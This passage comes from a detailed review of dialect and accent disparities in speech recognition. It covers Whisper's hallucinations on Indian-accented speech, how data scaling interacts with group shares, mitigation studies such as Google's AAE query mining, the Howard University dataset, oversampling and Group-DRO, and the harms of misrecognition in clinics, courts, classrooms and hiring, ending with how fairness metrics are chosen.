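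A few recordings probably account for much of this, since a single loop can add dozens of words. A different set of 511 recordings might give a very different average. The 95% confidence interval for large-v3's error rate runs from 9% to 44%, which includes the rates of both smaller models. The study is good evidence that large-v3 sometimes fails badly on Indian-accented speech, but weak evidence that it is less accurate than the smaller models overall.

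The five LLM systems had insertion rates of 0.7% to 3.1% on the same recordings. Qwen3-ASR 1.7B and Canary-Qwen had error rates of 7% to 8% on Indian accents, compared with about 6% on American ones. Newer systems have therefore come much closer to equal accuracy for Indian and American accents, at least for read sentences, than for Black and white Americans.

### Noise, masking and silence

Clean recordings may not show how well a system works for people on a noisy street or a bad connection. When sound is missing or unclear, the decoder relies more on learned text patterns, which could favour speakers of standard English. Ginjala and colleagues therefore repeated their tests after adding noise, echo or silence, or blanking out parts of the audio.

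Blanking out 30% of the audio made error rates more equal across ethnic groups by making everyone's transcripts worse. Qwen3-ASR 1.7B's overall error rate on Fair-Speech rose from 4.7% to 33.9%, and the ratio between the highest and lowest groups' error rates fell for all nine models. Echo had little effect on most systems, and strong echo raised Qwen3-ASR 1.7B's error rate only to 5.0%.

Moderate noise had a less even effect. With speech ten decibels louder than the noise, Qwen3-ASR 1.7B's error rate rose from 7.8% to 11.3% on Indian accents and from 5.8% to 7.4% on American ones, so the ratio between them grew from about 1.3 to 1.5. The study emphasises a larger increase, from 1.8 to 3.0, in the ratio between the highest and lowest error rates among six accent groups. But that figure depends on 99 Canadian recordings, whose error rate fell when the researchers added noise, and on 51 African-accented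 ones.

Adding a silent pause removes no speech, but it changed error rates very differently across accents. With a pause a quarter as long as the recording, Whisper small's error rate on African accents more than quadrupled, while its rate on Canadian accents barely changed. Longer pauses didn't have this effect. With a pause three-quarters as long as the recording, Whisper large-v3's error rate on accents from England rose from 7.7% to 30.4%, mostly because of inserted words. Its rate on Indian accents fell from 19.2% to 14.5%.

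The hallucinations probably occur when certain recordings push the decoder into a loop, and small changes to the audio determine which recordings do. Adding silence reduced the hallucinations and moved the problem to speakers from England, which shouldn't have happened if Indian pronunciation alone were the cause. An accent that is rare in the training data could still make these loops more likely.

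### Why scale can help one group and not another

Making a model "larger" can mean giving it more parameters or more training data, and new data may contain very little speech from the groups with the most errors. A simple calculation shows why that matters. Suppose a group's error rate depends on how many hours of similar speech are in the training data:

error rate = c × (group's share of the data × total hours)^(−b)

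The constant c sets the overall level, and b sets how quickly extra data helps. When we divide one group's rate by another's, c and the total hours cancel out:

relative gap = (larger share / smaller share)^b

If mainstream US English has 100 times as much training speech as another variety and b is 0.15, the relative gap is 2. If the two error rates are 10% and 20%, ten times as much data with the same mixture would lower them to about 7% and 14%. The absolute gap would shrink, but the relative gap would stay at 2 however much data the developer added. If all the new data were in mainstream US English, the rates would be 7% and 20%, and both gaps would widen.

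Real dialects share most of their words and sounds, so training on one helps with the others, and the true effect should be less extreme. More data of the same kind also seems to bring diminishing returns. When Ngo and colleagues increased a small model's training data from 50,000 to a million hours of web audio, its average error rate fell by only 2.1 points on short clips and 0.6 on long recordings, though a larger model might have improved more.

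How developers clean their data can also reduce a group's share of it. Ngo and colleagues compared each web transcript with a machine-generated one and discarded those that differed too much. The filter removed more than half of the audio and cut their test model's average error rate from 37.2% to 20.7%. But if the machine makes more errors on AAE, the filter will also discard correct transcripts of AAE more often.

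The text used to train LLMs has a similar problem. Mojarad and Tang cite a 2025 study by Deas and colleagues in which AAE made up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in open text collections, and common quality filters removed it more often than mainstream English. A larger LLM trained on such text will make stronger predictions about wording, but most of them will reflect standard English.

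Extra parameters can help a system separate similar sounds, which may be why Whisper made fewer substitutions on Indian accents as the model grew, but they don't make it recognize "she happy" as a complete sentence. In Mojarad and Tang's comparison of five systems, the larger or better-trained versions made fewer errors overall but did not consistently reduce the extra errors that came with a dropped consonant or a missing "is" or "are".

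## What reduces the gap?

Since more data and larger models haven't reliably closed the gap, developers need more targeted methods. They can search existing recordings for dialect speech, pay people to record more of it, or change how a model learns from it. Most of the measured gains are modest, and one disappeared when researchers tested the system on new recordings.

### Finding AAE in voice queries

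Google has a large collection of spoken search queries, but it doesn't know which ones contain AAE. *Improving Speech Recognition for African American English With Audio Classification* describes a classifier trained to find them. Its AAE examples were about 20 hours of CORAAL and 23 hours of YouTube audio, and its non-AAE examples came from YouTube and Common Voice. The researchers ran it on queries from parts of the South where AAE is common and from the 70 largest US metropolitan areas. It picked out 8.4 million queries, equal to about 1.8% of Google's untranscribed training data.

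A larger recogniser, the teacher, then transcribed these queries, and the researchers fine-tuned the voice search recogniser, the student, on those transcripts. The teacher had 600 million parameters and could use the sound before and after a word. The student had 120 million and had to transcribe people as they spoke. The researchers used CORAAL only to train the classifier, so the student learned from short queries like those it would handle in use rather than from long interviews.

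They measured disparity as the relative gap minus one:

disparity = (WER on AAE − WER on other speech) / WER on other speech

These are the results on the main test set, whose AAE queries came from the South:

| Queries used for fine-tuning | WER, other speech | WER, AAE | Absolute gap | Disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2% | 6.5% | 1.3 points | 25.0% |
| South and large cities | 5.2% | 6.0% | 0.8 points | 15.4% |
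| Large cities only | 5.4% | 6.3% | 0.9 points | 16.7% |
| South only | 5.5% | 6.1% | 0.6 points | 10.9% |

The article reports that the best model cut AAE errors by 7.7% and the disparity by 38.9%. Both figures come from the same improvement of half a percentage point, which is 7.7% of the original 6.5% error rate but about 39% of the original 1.3-point gap. For someone speaking AAE, this means one fewer error in every 200 words.

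A smaller disparity also doesn't always mean a better system. Fine-tuning on southern queries alone gave the smallest disparity, but it produced more errors for both groups than fine-tuning on the full set of queries. The gap narrowed partly because recognition of other speech got worse.

On a second test set, drawn from the large cities, the AAE error rate fell only from 6.6% to 6.4%, and the disparity fell by 15.1%. The researchers had also used the classifier to choose the test queries, so neither result measures how well the system recognizes AAE that the classifier misses, which may be a large share. On one set of 100 queries that people had labelled by dialect, the classifier found 94.7% of the AAE, but it found only 37% on a set of 200 and 31% on a fuller set. As a next step, the researchers suggest testing on queries that the classifier didn't select.

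The student may also copy the teacher's mistakes. If the teacher transcribes "he a pastor" as "he's a pastor", the student learns to do the same. Occasional random mistakes do little harm, because millions of other examples outweigh them, but a mistake the teacher makes nearly every time gives the student consistent evidence for the wrong answer. The method can still help as long as the teacher transcribes AAE better than the student, which the improvement suggests. But the article doesn't give the teacher's error rate on AAE, so we can't tell how many of its mistakes the student learned.

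### Recording new speech at Howard University

Mining can only find speech that people use with their devices. Heldreth explains in *A partnership with Howard University to improve speech technology for Black voices* (2023) that many Black users shift away from AAE so that voice products will recognize their speech. As a result, even a classifier built to look for natural AAE can find little of it in Google's own recordings.

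Google and Howard, a historically Black university in Washington, announced Project Elevate Black Voices in September 2023 to collect more recordings of African American English. Google provided funding and infrastructure in return for a licence to use the recordings commercially. Howard recruited the participants, managed the transcription companies and kept ownership of the data.

*Howard University and Google Research Enhance A.I. Speech Recognition* (The Dig at Howard University) reports that the first version of the dataset came out in June 2025 with 600 hours of speech from 32 states. More than 530 people took part, according to *How Howard University Is Helping Tech Understand Black Speech* (Washingtonian, 2025). They spent three weeks answering questions such as "What are your hobbies?", and a Black-owned company transcribed the answers.

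That is nearly four times as much speech as CORAAL contains, but far less than mining can produce. If the 8.4 million queries that Google mined lasted three seconds each, they would add up to 7,000 hours. The Howard recordings should be closer to how people talk when they aren't adjusting to a machine. Humans transcribed them, so the transcripts don't repeat a teacher model's errors.

Besides Google, only historically Black colleges and universities can use the recordings, and they have to apply for a specific project. Howard described this as the initial arrangement, so access may widen later.

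In *Howard University And Google Are Teaching AI To Understand Black Voices*, Hill (2026) reported in October that the two partners were using the dataset to improve speech recognition for Black users. Neither seems to have published error rates from before and after training on it, so the dataset is promising, but its effect on the gap is still unknown.

### Fine-tuning on CORAAL

A more direct approach is to fine-tune a recogniser on existing AAE recordings. Li and colleagues did this with Whisper large-v2, using half of the utterances in CORAAL's 2021 release and training only the decoder. On other CORAAL utterances, the average error rate fell by about a fifth, from 34.35% to 27.15%.

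They then tried the fine-tuned model on the documentary about Princeville, one of the towns in the training data. Its error rate on the residents' speech was 82.07%, up from 29.31% before fine-tuning.

This looks like severe overfitting, in which a model learns patterns that hold in its training data but not elsewhere. Fine-tuning reinforces any pattern that lowers the error on the training recordings, whether or not it has to do with AAE. A model could learn many of CORAAL's peculiarities, such as clips that end at every brief pause, transcripts that keep fillers and restarts, and tape hiss.

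Li and colleagues don't report what kinds of errors the model made on the film. Transcription style alone probably doesn't explain them, since the choice of reference transcript changed error rates on CORAAL by only about 5 points in Heuser and colleagues' study. An error rate above 80% suggests that the model was leaving out long stretches of speech or adding words that nobody said. The sample was small, but an increase of more than 50 points is too large to dismiss.

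The improvement within CORAAL may also be less general than it looks. Li and colleagues divided the corpus by utterance, so the same person's speech could be in both the training and the test data. Some of the 7-point gain could come from learning those particular voices, microphones and topics.

Other fine-tuned models have transferred better. Training Whisper on old interviews from the American South improved its results on CORAAL, a separate collection. *WAXAL* (2026) describes 2,340 hours of transcribed speech from people talking about pictures in 19 African languages. Fine-tuning on it cut the average error rate of Whisper large-v3 by up to 58%, and the fine-tuned models also worked on three outside collections. Whisper had more room to improve on those languages than on AAE, so the gains aren't comparable, but they show that a model fine-tuned on one collection can still work on others.

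Lowering the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model, can also help. When Google's researchers first fine-tuned their student model, its error rate on other speech rose slightly, which they attributed to overfitting. After they cut the learning rate to a third of its original value, that increase disappeared and the AAE error rate fell from 6.2% to 6.0%. A developer who tests only on held-out parts of the training collection could miss a failure like the one on the Princeville film.

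### Giving one group more weight

Ordinary training minimises the average error over all recordings, so a group that supplies 1% of the speech has about 1% of the influence. Developers can increase that influence by oversampling, which means giving the group's speech more than its natural share of the training data.

Dheram, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Fairness in Speech Recognition*, tested this at Amazon on speech to its voice assistant. They didn't know individual users' backgrounds, so they chose 431 ZIP codes (US postal areas) where the recogniser had done badly and at least 75% of residents belonged to one census category. They don't name the category, so we can't assume that these users spoke AAE. Speech from these users made up 0.8% of the training data. Oversampling raised this to 9%, using transcripts from a teacher model.

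Their other method was to tell the recogniser which group a speaker belonged to. They added two numbers to its input, one for the 431 ZIP codes and one for everywhere else, so that it could learn to interpret the same sound differently for each group. The table shows the effects, with changes in WER relative to each group's original rate:

| Method | WER in the 431 ZIP codes | WER elsewhere | Disparity |
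|---|---|---|---|
| Original system | – | – | 56.3% |
| Oversampling | 5.0% lower | 1.6% higher | 46.2% |
| Group label | 10.0% lower | 1.6% higher | 38.5% |
| Both | 9.0% lower | 1.6% higher | 40.0% |

Oversampling reduced the disparity by 17.9%, and using the group label reduced it by 31.6%. Both reductions came partly from more errors for other speakers. If those speakers' error rate had stayed the same, the disparity would have been 48.5% with oversampling and 40.7% with the group label. Because they account for more than 99% of the speech, the total number of errors rose slightly.

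Dheram and colleagues had expected the two methods to work better together. They suspected that ZIP codes were too crude and trained a classifier to check. It classified only 40% of the oversampled utterances as sounding like the group they were supposed to represent. The test data for the 431 ZIP codes also totaled only two hours, so the small difference between using the label alone and using both methods may be due to chance.

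People also had more trouble transcribing the group's speech. Three transcribers working separately produced three different versions of 26% of the group's utterances, compared with 17% of everyone else's. Using human transcribers instead of a teacher model therefore doesn't guarantee accurate training transcripts unless the transcribers know the dialect.

### Training for the group with the most errors

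Developers can also change what the training process tries to minimise. Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group-DRO) replaces the average error with the error of whichever group is doing worst:

ordinary training: minimise the average loss over all utterances

Group-DRO: minimise the largest of the groups' average losses

The loss measures how far the model's output is from the correct transcript. As one group improves, another becomes the worst-performing, and training shifts towards it.

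In *Towards Fair ASR For Second Language Speakers Using Fairness Prompted Finetuning*, Swain, Maji and colleagues (2025) tried this on conversations from the Edinburgh International Accents of English Corpus, with speakers from 26 accent groups. They also combined ordinary training with Group-DRO and two other techniques. One penalises overconfident outputs, and the other encourages the model to rely on patterns that hold across groups.

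The table compares ordinary fine-tuning with the combined method on five sizes of Whisper and two of Seamless, a speech and translation model from Meta. The average gives each accent group equal weight, and the gap is the difference between the highest and lowest groups' error rates:

| Model | Average WER, ordinary | Average WER, combined | Gap, ordinary | Gap, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper tiny | 48.9% | 41.0% | 54.1 points | 57.8 points |
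| Whisper base | 38.7% | 33.7% | 47.9 points | 59.8 points |
| Whisper small | 32.9% | 30.3% | 39.4 points | 45.1 points |
| Whisper medium | 31.8% | 28.2% | 47.6 points | 35.3 points |
| Whisper large | 26.7% | 24.1% | 30.1 points | 30.8 points |
| Seamless medium | 40.5% | 29.0% | 50.8 points | 29.0 points |
| Seamless large | 29.4% | 27.1% | 43.3 points | 37.6 points |

The combined method lowered the average error rate for all seven models but narrowed the gap for only three. Group-DRO by itself did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on Whisper large, with an average of 33.3% and a gap of 37.6 points, even though it is designed to reduce the highest group error rate. One possible reason is that a group can have the highest error rate because its recordings are noisy. Giving that group more weight in training then helps it little and leaves less weight for the other groups.

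Most of the benefit came from ordinary fine-tuning. Before it, Whisper large had an average error rate of 58.3% and a gap of 114 points. But Swain and colleagues trained and tested on the same corpus, so their models could have the same problem as the one Li and colleagues trained on CORAAL. Their corpus also has only about 40 hours of speech, and a few speakers can greatly change the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest error rates out of 26.

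Group-DRO also requires a group label for every recording. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026), a survey of fairness research, describes an alternative in which software sorts recordings into clusters by sound and training gives more weight to neglected clusters. Dheram and colleagues formed such clusters from users' voices alone. Their system's error rate was 65% higher on the worst-performing tenth of clusters than on the rest, a wider gap than they had found when they grouped users by ZIP code. They haven't reported using the clusters to reduce the gap.

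### Training on particular dialect features

All these methods treat a dialect as a single category. Mojarad and Tang propose choosing training utterances by the features they contain, prioritising those that cause the most errors. A developer might, for instance, look for sentences like "she happy" instead of adding AAE recordings at random. In their 2025 study, Mojarad and Tang also suggested marking dropped consonants and "-in" endings in the training data so a recogniser could learn them explicitly.

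Nobody seems to have tested either idea on AAE. Selecting for the null copula would be easier to try, because CORAAL's transcripts already show where "is" or "are" is missing. Marking dropped consonants would be much harder, since even human annotators often disagree about them.

The closest available test is in *Few-Shot Synthetic Accented Speech for ASR Fine-Tuning* (2026), which describes training a recogniser on computer-generated Indian and Korean English. One version used an LLM to change individual sounds to match the accent, and another changed sounds at random. The randomly changed speech was much less natural, but training on it worked nearly as well for Indian English and only modestly worse for Korean English.

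Much of the benefit therefore came from training the recogniser on varied pronunciation of any kind, though matching the accent did matter when there was little training data. A trial of feature-targeted training for AAE would need a similar control. For example, developers could train one recogniser on utterances rich in the null copula and another on an equal amount of randomly chosen AAE to see whether the targeting itself helped.

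### Consent, payment and surveillance

Any method that needs more dialect speech depends on its speakers, who may have good reasons to be wary. Lucretia Williams, who led the Howard project, told Washingtonian that researchers who work in vulnerable communities often gain more from a study than the participants do. Her team paid people up to $599 each and, before anyone signed up, held public events in several cities where Black panellists discussed AI and data privacy. Flannery reports in *AI and HU* that participants received newsletters after the dataset was complete, and that Williams wanted to avoid the reaction "you're just taking our data".

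Mining users' queries involves no such contact. The Google article describes the queries as anonymised, but it doesn't mention paying users or asking their permission to sort their speech by dialect with a classifier. Anonymising the queries protects users from some harms, but it doesn't give them a say in how a company uses their voices. Heldreth acknowledges that trust has been a problem for technology companies, and calls Google's privacy rules a "positive constraint" on collecting AAE.

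A dialect classifier for AAE could also serve as a rough way to identify callers by race, because most people who speak AAE are Black. Flannery cites a 2024 study in *Nature* in which language models produced output reflecting strongly negative stereotypes about AAE speakers. A company that stored a dialect label with each account could expose its customers to that kind of prejudice in other products. Amazon's group label raises a similar concern, because the recogniser requires it every time someone speaks. Neither company's article describes using the labels for anything except speech recognition.

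Howard addressed misuse by keeping ownership of the recordings and deciding who gets access. This gives a Black institution control over later uses, although Google secured its commercial rights at the start. However, researchers at most universities can't use the recordings to check whether Google's products have improved. CORAAL, by contrast, is open access, which made the 2020 audit possible, but the people interviewed in Detroit in 1966 could not have foreseen that their conversations would train speech recognisers.

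Consent is also hard to withdraw once training is over. Deleting a participant's recordings from a university's archive doesn't remove what a model has already learned from them. A developer would usually have to retrain the model without those recordings, so participants need to know before they sign up whether anyone has promised to do that.

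## What do recognition errors cost the people who are misheard?

A recognition error can make someone lose a few seconds repeating a command, or it can put a false statement in a court record. The everyday effects are better documented because researchers have asked people about them directly.

### What users report

In a 2021 study, Mengesha and colleagues had 30 African Americans keep a diary of their use of voice technology for two weeks. One participant's phone called the wrong person. Another dictated a message that came out meaning the opposite of what they intended, which wasted a lot of someone else's time. When errors happened, 77% felt frustrated, about half felt angry and about a third felt anxious. All but two participants said they changed how they spoke to get better results.

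These percentages don't show how common such reactions are among African Americans in general. The researchers chose participants from 1,865 people who answered a screening survey, and accepted only those who believed that errors happened because of the way they spoke. Anyone who believes this has a reason to change their speech. The study also had no white comparison group, and Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that some problems, such as calling the wrong contact, might be just as common for other users.

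Most participants blamed the technology, often because they thought its makers hadn't designed it for accents or slang. Five of the 30 blamed the way they had spoken. Six said that their race came to mind when errors happened. When asked whether they had to change their speech because the technology doesn't understand people of their racial group, 15 of the 28 who answered agreed and nine disagreed. The article later suggests that African Americans attribute errors to their race rather than to the system, but this doesn't fit these answers well.

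### The same errors, different effects

Wenzel and colleagues (2023) made the comparison the diary study lacked. In *Can Voice Assistants Be Microaggressors?*, they tested whether recognition errors affect Black users the way microaggressions do. Microaggressions are small everyday slights, often unintended, such as repeatedly asking someone to say something again.

The researchers recruited 54 Black and 54 white Americans who regularly used voice technology, and had them try out a new assistant over a video call. The assistant was actually a researcher playing prepared replies in a computer-generated voice, so participants' accents didn't affect how many errors they got. Each participant made three warm-up requests and eleven main ones. For a randomly chosen half of them, the assistant got one of the 14 requests wrong (7.1%), and for the other half it got five wrong (35.7%). In one error,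 it set a timer for 13 seconds instead of 30.

Black participants who got more errors were more self-conscious, had lower self-esteem and reported fewer positive feelings than Black participants who got fewer. They also rated the assistant lower, at an average of 4.46 compared with 5.30, a difference of about one standard deviation. White participants' ratings did not differ significantly, averaging 5.06 with more errors and 4.77 with fewer. Their self-esteem was also lower with more errors, but the effect was smaller than for Black participants.

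Both groups got the same errors, so accuracy can't explain why they reacted differently. Wenzel and colleagues argue that a misunderstanding reminds Black users of stereotypes about how they speak, while white users can blame a faulty product. If so, a recogniser with equal error rates for both groups could still harm Black users more.

The study measured these effects once, immediately after a short session, with about 27 people for each combination of race and error rate. The researchers based the 35.7% figure on the 2020 audit's error rate for Black speakers, but the audit counted wrong words and the experiment counted failed requests. A system that gets a third of the words wrong may fail on far more than a third of requests, or on fewer if it gets the important words right. The experiment therefore shows how frequent failures affect people, but not how much harm the gap in the audit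 causes.

### The work of being understood

People often change how they speak to suit a listener, which linguists call accommodation. In Scientific American's *Speech Recognition Tech Is Yet Another Example of Bias*, a writer describes saying her name to Siri as "Clow-dia" three times before giving up and using the American pronunciation, which Siri recognised. She has since stopped using Siri.

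Liang and Wassink (2026), in *This Wasn't Made for Me*, asked 215 people at four sites how they deal with such failures. The participants were mostly Black in Atlanta, Black or French Creole on the Gulf Coast, Caribbean Hispanic or Black in Miami Beach, and Native American in Tucson. They could choose several answers:

| Response when a system fails | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Repeat the request | 82.8% |
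| Speak louder | 72.9%* |
| Slow down | 71.3%* |
| Do the task by hand | 69.0%* |
| Pronounce words more carefully | 66.7%* |
| Change the words | 59.7%* |
| Stop using the technology | 49.8% |
| Imitate the voice assistant | 26.5% |
| Ask another person to operate it | 21.9% |

\* Excludes Atlanta, where an earlier version of the survey asked only about changing one's speech in general. There, 58.1% said they did.

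Some participants described this as hiding part of who they are. One on the Gulf Coast said, "I put on my white voice when I use it." Another, in Atlanta, said, "I feel inadequate speaking my own first language." A Navajo speaker in Tucson always thought first that she was doing something wrong when the technology failed, even though she felt it wasn't made for her community.

Liang and Wassink interpret the 49.8% as the share of people who gave up speech recognition completely. That is probably too high, because everyone in the study said they regularly used voice technology. "Stop using the technology" was also one option in a list of responses to a failure, so some people may have meant only that they gave up on that attempt or product. The share was highest in Tucson, at 80%, but only 25 people took part there.

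This study had no comparison group of mainstream speakers either, and everyone sometimes repeats a command to a phone. It shows that accommodation is common in these communities, but not how much more common it is than among other people. The effort may not help, since earlier tests found that speaking slowly doesn't reliably improve a transcript.

Despite these experiences, 75.5% of participants were willing to provide voice recordings to improve recognition. An Atlanta participant who said the errors left them "embarrassed, sad, and defeated" was also willing, but expected to be paid.

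### Why word error rate misses this work

WER doesn't record how a person would have preferred to speak, or how many times they had already tried. Suppose four people want to say "call my sister at work" to a phone:

| What the user does | Words scored | Errors | WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaks naturally, and it works | 5 | 0 | 0% |
| Speaks naturally, gets two words wrong in the transcript, then repeats it in a different accent | 10 | 2 | 20% |
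| Changes accent before every request | 5 | 0 | 0% |
| Has given up and taps the screen | 0 | 0 | – |

The first and third users have the same WER, although only the third has to think about every sentence before saying it. The fourth doesn't appear in the data, so the average WER falls when the people with the most errors stop using the product.

The measured gap therefore depends on where the recordings come from. CORAAL's interviews show roughly how large the gap would be if nobody adapted to the machine, while a company's own recordings only show what remains after users have changed how they speak or stopped using the product. This may be one reason the gap on Google's voice queries was so much smaller than in the 2020 audit, although short queries are also easier to transcribe than interviews.

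WER also doesn't measure how long a mistake takes to fix. One participant in the diary study complained that she had to reread every word of a dictated message and might as well have typed it. She would have had to do most of that rereading whether the message contained one error or five.

### Clinical notes

When doctors dictate their notes, their own accents affect the errors. When they use "ambient" tools, which transcribe the whole visit, the patient's accent matters too. Axios' *AI can't hear everyone equally* (2025) lists these tools among the places where dialect errors could affect people's records.

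*Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition*, a review of research on clinical documentation, cites a word error rate of about 7.4% for notes produced by speech recognition, compared with 0.4% for professional transcription. Many of the errors were clinically significant. The review found recurring mistakes in drug names, measurements, negation, and whether a problem was on the left or right side of the body.

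Conversation is much harder to transcribe than dictation. *Decoding disparities* tested four systems on home visits between nurses and Black and white patients. Amazon's general service was the most accurate overall, with a median error rate of 39%. On utterances of fewer than five words, its error rate was 86%, mainly because it attributed words to the wrong speaker. These errors could be serious in a medical conversation, where a patient may answer an important question with a single "no".

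Errors like these can hurt patients, and Mengesha and colleagues cite a 2018 article on medical malpractice as evidence. These findings don't establish that patients who speak AAE suffer more injuries or worse treatment because of recognition errors, but the risk is plausible because error rates for Black speakers have been much higher in other settings. The size of the risk would depend on how often clinicians notice mistakes before signing the note, and a busy clinician could easily miss a wrong word that makes sense in context.

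### Court and police transcripts

Recognisers can be fairly compared only with real human listeners, who also make mistakes. In *Testifying While Black*, Jones, Kalbfeld and colleagues (2019) tested how well court reporters in Philadelphia transcribe AAE. Court reporters produce the official record of what witnesses say, and they must be 95% or 98% accurate to be certified, depending on the organisation. But the certification tests don't measure how well they transcribe nonstandard dialects.

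Vice reported that 27 certified court reporters each transcribed 83 recorded sentences of everyday AAE from nine speakers. Their average accuracy was 82.9%. Language Magazine reported that only 59.5% of the transcribed sentences were accurate and 11% made no sense. Errors changed the content of what the speaker said in 31% of the 2,241 transcriptions, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *Study shows court reporters transcribe testimony by African Americans incorrectly* (2019). Jones and colleagues found that some errors changed who had done what, and under what circumstances.

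Taylor Jones told Vice that some of the errors were harmless because nobody could interpret them. A lawyer who reads a meaningless sentence knows to check the recording, but gets no such warning from a fluent sentence with the wrong meaning. A recogniser with a strong language model is likely to make this second kind of error, so it could have a lower WER than a human reporter and still do more damage.

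The reporters may make fewer errors in a real courtroom than they did in the experiment. The JCR's *NCRA and PCRA respond to article on accuracy of transcription* (2019), which introduces a letter from two court reporters' associations, describes the test material as selected sentences that volunteers heard on tape. In court, a reporter would know what the case was about and could ask a witness to repeat an answer. The experiment is still good evidence that certified reporters often misunderstand AAE.

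The reporters' 17% shortfall and the audit's 35% error rate come from different speech, so they don't show that people are twice as accurate as machines. Walker (2026), in *Evidence and Assessing Verbatim Transcription Quality of Black English*, tested private transcription services of the kind that American courts and lawyers use. Both human and AI transcription had more mistakes on Black English than on Standard American English, and the mistakes often changed or obscured the meaning in legally relevant ways. Replacing human transcribers with software, or the reverse, therefore wouldn't remove the problem by itself.

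An accurate transcript can also be misread. *Black English for Lawyers*, a guide to the dialect's grammar, discusses a sentence that an outsider would take to mean that a man tried to break into a building, but that probably means only that he had wanted or intended to. The guide argues that courts have misunderstood similar sentences. A system that "corrects" AAE grammar could make this worse by writing the outsider's interpretation into the record, so readers could not see what the witness said.

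These studies document errors that could affect a case, but they don't link any specific error to a wrongful conviction or a lost appeal. There is even less evidence on police transcripts. Cunningham and colleagues include policing among the settings where misrecognition can affect people's safety, but nobody seems to have published a comparison of error rates by dialect for police interviews or body-camera recordings.

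The Philadelphia researchers want certification exams to test court reporters on AAE as well as mainstream English, rather than have courts provide interpreters for AAE speakers, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019). Courts could require the same test for transcription software.

### Captions, classrooms and job interviews

Tatman's tests of YouTube showed that captions can be less accurate for some dialects. These errors harm deaf viewers as well as speakers. Deaf viewers may have no other way to follow what someone is saying, and they can't easily tell whether an odd phrase came from the speaker or the captions. An error rate alone doesn't measure this harm. That would require testing how much viewers understand with captions of different accuracy.

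Axios reports that schools also use speech recognition in oral reading tests. A child who reads "test" aloud as "tes" may have read it correctly in her own dialect, but if the software transcribes a different word, it could record a reading mistake. People have made this kind of error with serious results. Mengesha and colleagues describe a 1979 court case in Ann Arbor, Michigan, where schools had wrongly placed eleven African American children in special education after teachers and standardised tests failed to recognise their command of English. It is not known whether reading software has led to similar decisions.

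Some employers use AI to transcribe interview answers and score them on clarity, sentiment or keywords. Even a moderate difference in accuracy can matter a great deal when a score depends on several words. Suppose a screening program looks for five skills, and a candidate mentions all of them. If the recogniser gets each one right 90% of the time, and errors are independent, the chance that all five appear in the transcript is:

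0.9⁵ = 0.59

If a full score requires the system to recognize all five words, an applicant's chance of getting one is 0.9⁵, or 0.59, at 90% accuracy per word and 0.8⁵, or 0.33, at 80%. A difference of 10 percentage points on each word becomes a difference of 26 points in the chance of a full score. This calculation shows how misrecognition could keep someone from getting an interview, but it isn't evidence that this has happened. Applicants rarely see the transcript, so they would have trouble finding out.

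### When a model judges the voice itself

Someone can also suffer for an accent that a listener understands. At the 2013 trial of George Zimmerman for killing Trayvon Martin, Martin's friend Rachel Jeantel testified in AAE. Criminal Legal News reports that a juror called her "hard to understand" and "not credible". A better transcript might have helped the juror understand her words without making the juror believe them.

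Recognisers only produce text, but multimodal models take in sound directly and may be asked for an opinion of the speaker as well as a transcript. *Accent bias* (Schlosser, 2026) reported in November on a University of Washington study of how such models score interviews and tests. Models from Google and OpenAI gave American and British speakers higher scores than Chinese and Nigerian speakers, even though everyone read the same script.

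Since the words were the same, the content of the answers can't explain the difference. The models might have misheard some words, or they might have heard them all and scored the accent lower. A researcher could separate these effects by having a model score the script as text, then its own transcript of the recording, and finally the recording itself:

script score − audio score = (script score − transcript score) + (transcript score − audio score)

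The difference between the script's score and the transcript's score is the effect of mishearing, and the difference between the transcript's score and the recording's score is the effect of everything else in the recording. Suppose the script scores 8 out of 10, the model's transcript of a Nigerian speaker scores 7.5, and the recording scores 7. Mishearing then accounts for half a point and the sound of the recording for the other half. The method is imperfect because a model may not use the words in its transcript when it scores audio. The second difference could also reflect pace or microphone quality, so the recordings would need to be similar in both.

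Better recognition would fix only the first problem. An employer could fix the second by having a model score a transcript instead of a recording, but candidates' scores would then depend entirely on the transcript's accuracy. A language test may be partly meant to measure pronunciation, but marking down a job applicant for an accent is much harder to justify if the interviewer can understand every word.

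Other studies suggest that the size of the effect varies with the model and the task. *VIBE* (2026) used recordings of real people to measure how much audio models' open-ended answers changed with the speaker's accent. For 24 second-language speakers, the average difference was largest when the models gave advice (8.25 on the study's scale) and smallest when they reviewed candidates (1.97). This is somewhat reassuring about hiring, although a small difference can still decide between closely matched candidates.

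Accent may also affect how useful a model's advice is, but the evidence is mixed. In *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026), a second model judged pairs of answers given to speakers with different accents. It chose the answers given to speakers with Eastern European accents only 31.6% of the time. Those answers were less helpful but not noticeably less polite, so a user would have little reason to suspect a problem. But when the judging model picked the best and worst answers from larger groups, no accent differed significantly from mainstream US English.

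A model's explanation of its score may not reveal whether accent played a part, so an employer can't rely on a sensible explanation to rule out accent as a reason for an applicant's low interview score. Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Louder, Longer, Livelier*, tested six models that judge the quality of speech. All six tended to give louder audio higher scores, but their explanations rarely mentioned the feature of the sound that had changed the score. The experiment varied loudness, content and emotional delivery, but not accent.

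## When is a difference in accuracy unfair, and how should it be reported?

Recognition errors can waste a caller's time or keep an applicant from getting a job, but a difference in error rates doesn't by itself show that a developer has wronged anyone. It's also unclear which difference to use, because the usual measures can rank the same systems in opposite orders.

### Measures that disagree

Three of the nine models that Ginjala and colleagues tested on Fair-Speech each come out best on a different measure:

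| | wav2vec 2.0 large | Whisper large-v3 | Qwen3-ASR 1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| WER, Black speakers | 41.6% | 10.2% | **8.5%** |
| WER, white speakers | 26.3% | 9.4% | 2.8% |
| Absolute gap, Black and white speakers | 15.3 points | **0.8 points** | 5.7 points |
| Ratio of highest to lowest of seven ethnic groups | **1.6** | 3.1 | 3.0 |

Hardly anyone would choose wav2vec 2.0, despite its low ratio, because its accuracy is also low. Ginjala and colleagues call this result "low-accuracy parity" and recommend reporting each group's error rate along with a relative measure. The comparison group also matters, since Whisper's ratio is only 1.1 if we compare Black speakers with white speakers alone.

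The measures disagree because they answer different questions:

| Measure | Question it answers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute gap | How many more errors per hundred words does one group get? | Whether the system is any good for either group |
| Ratio | How many times as many errors does one group get? | Whether the extra errors are numerous enough to matter |
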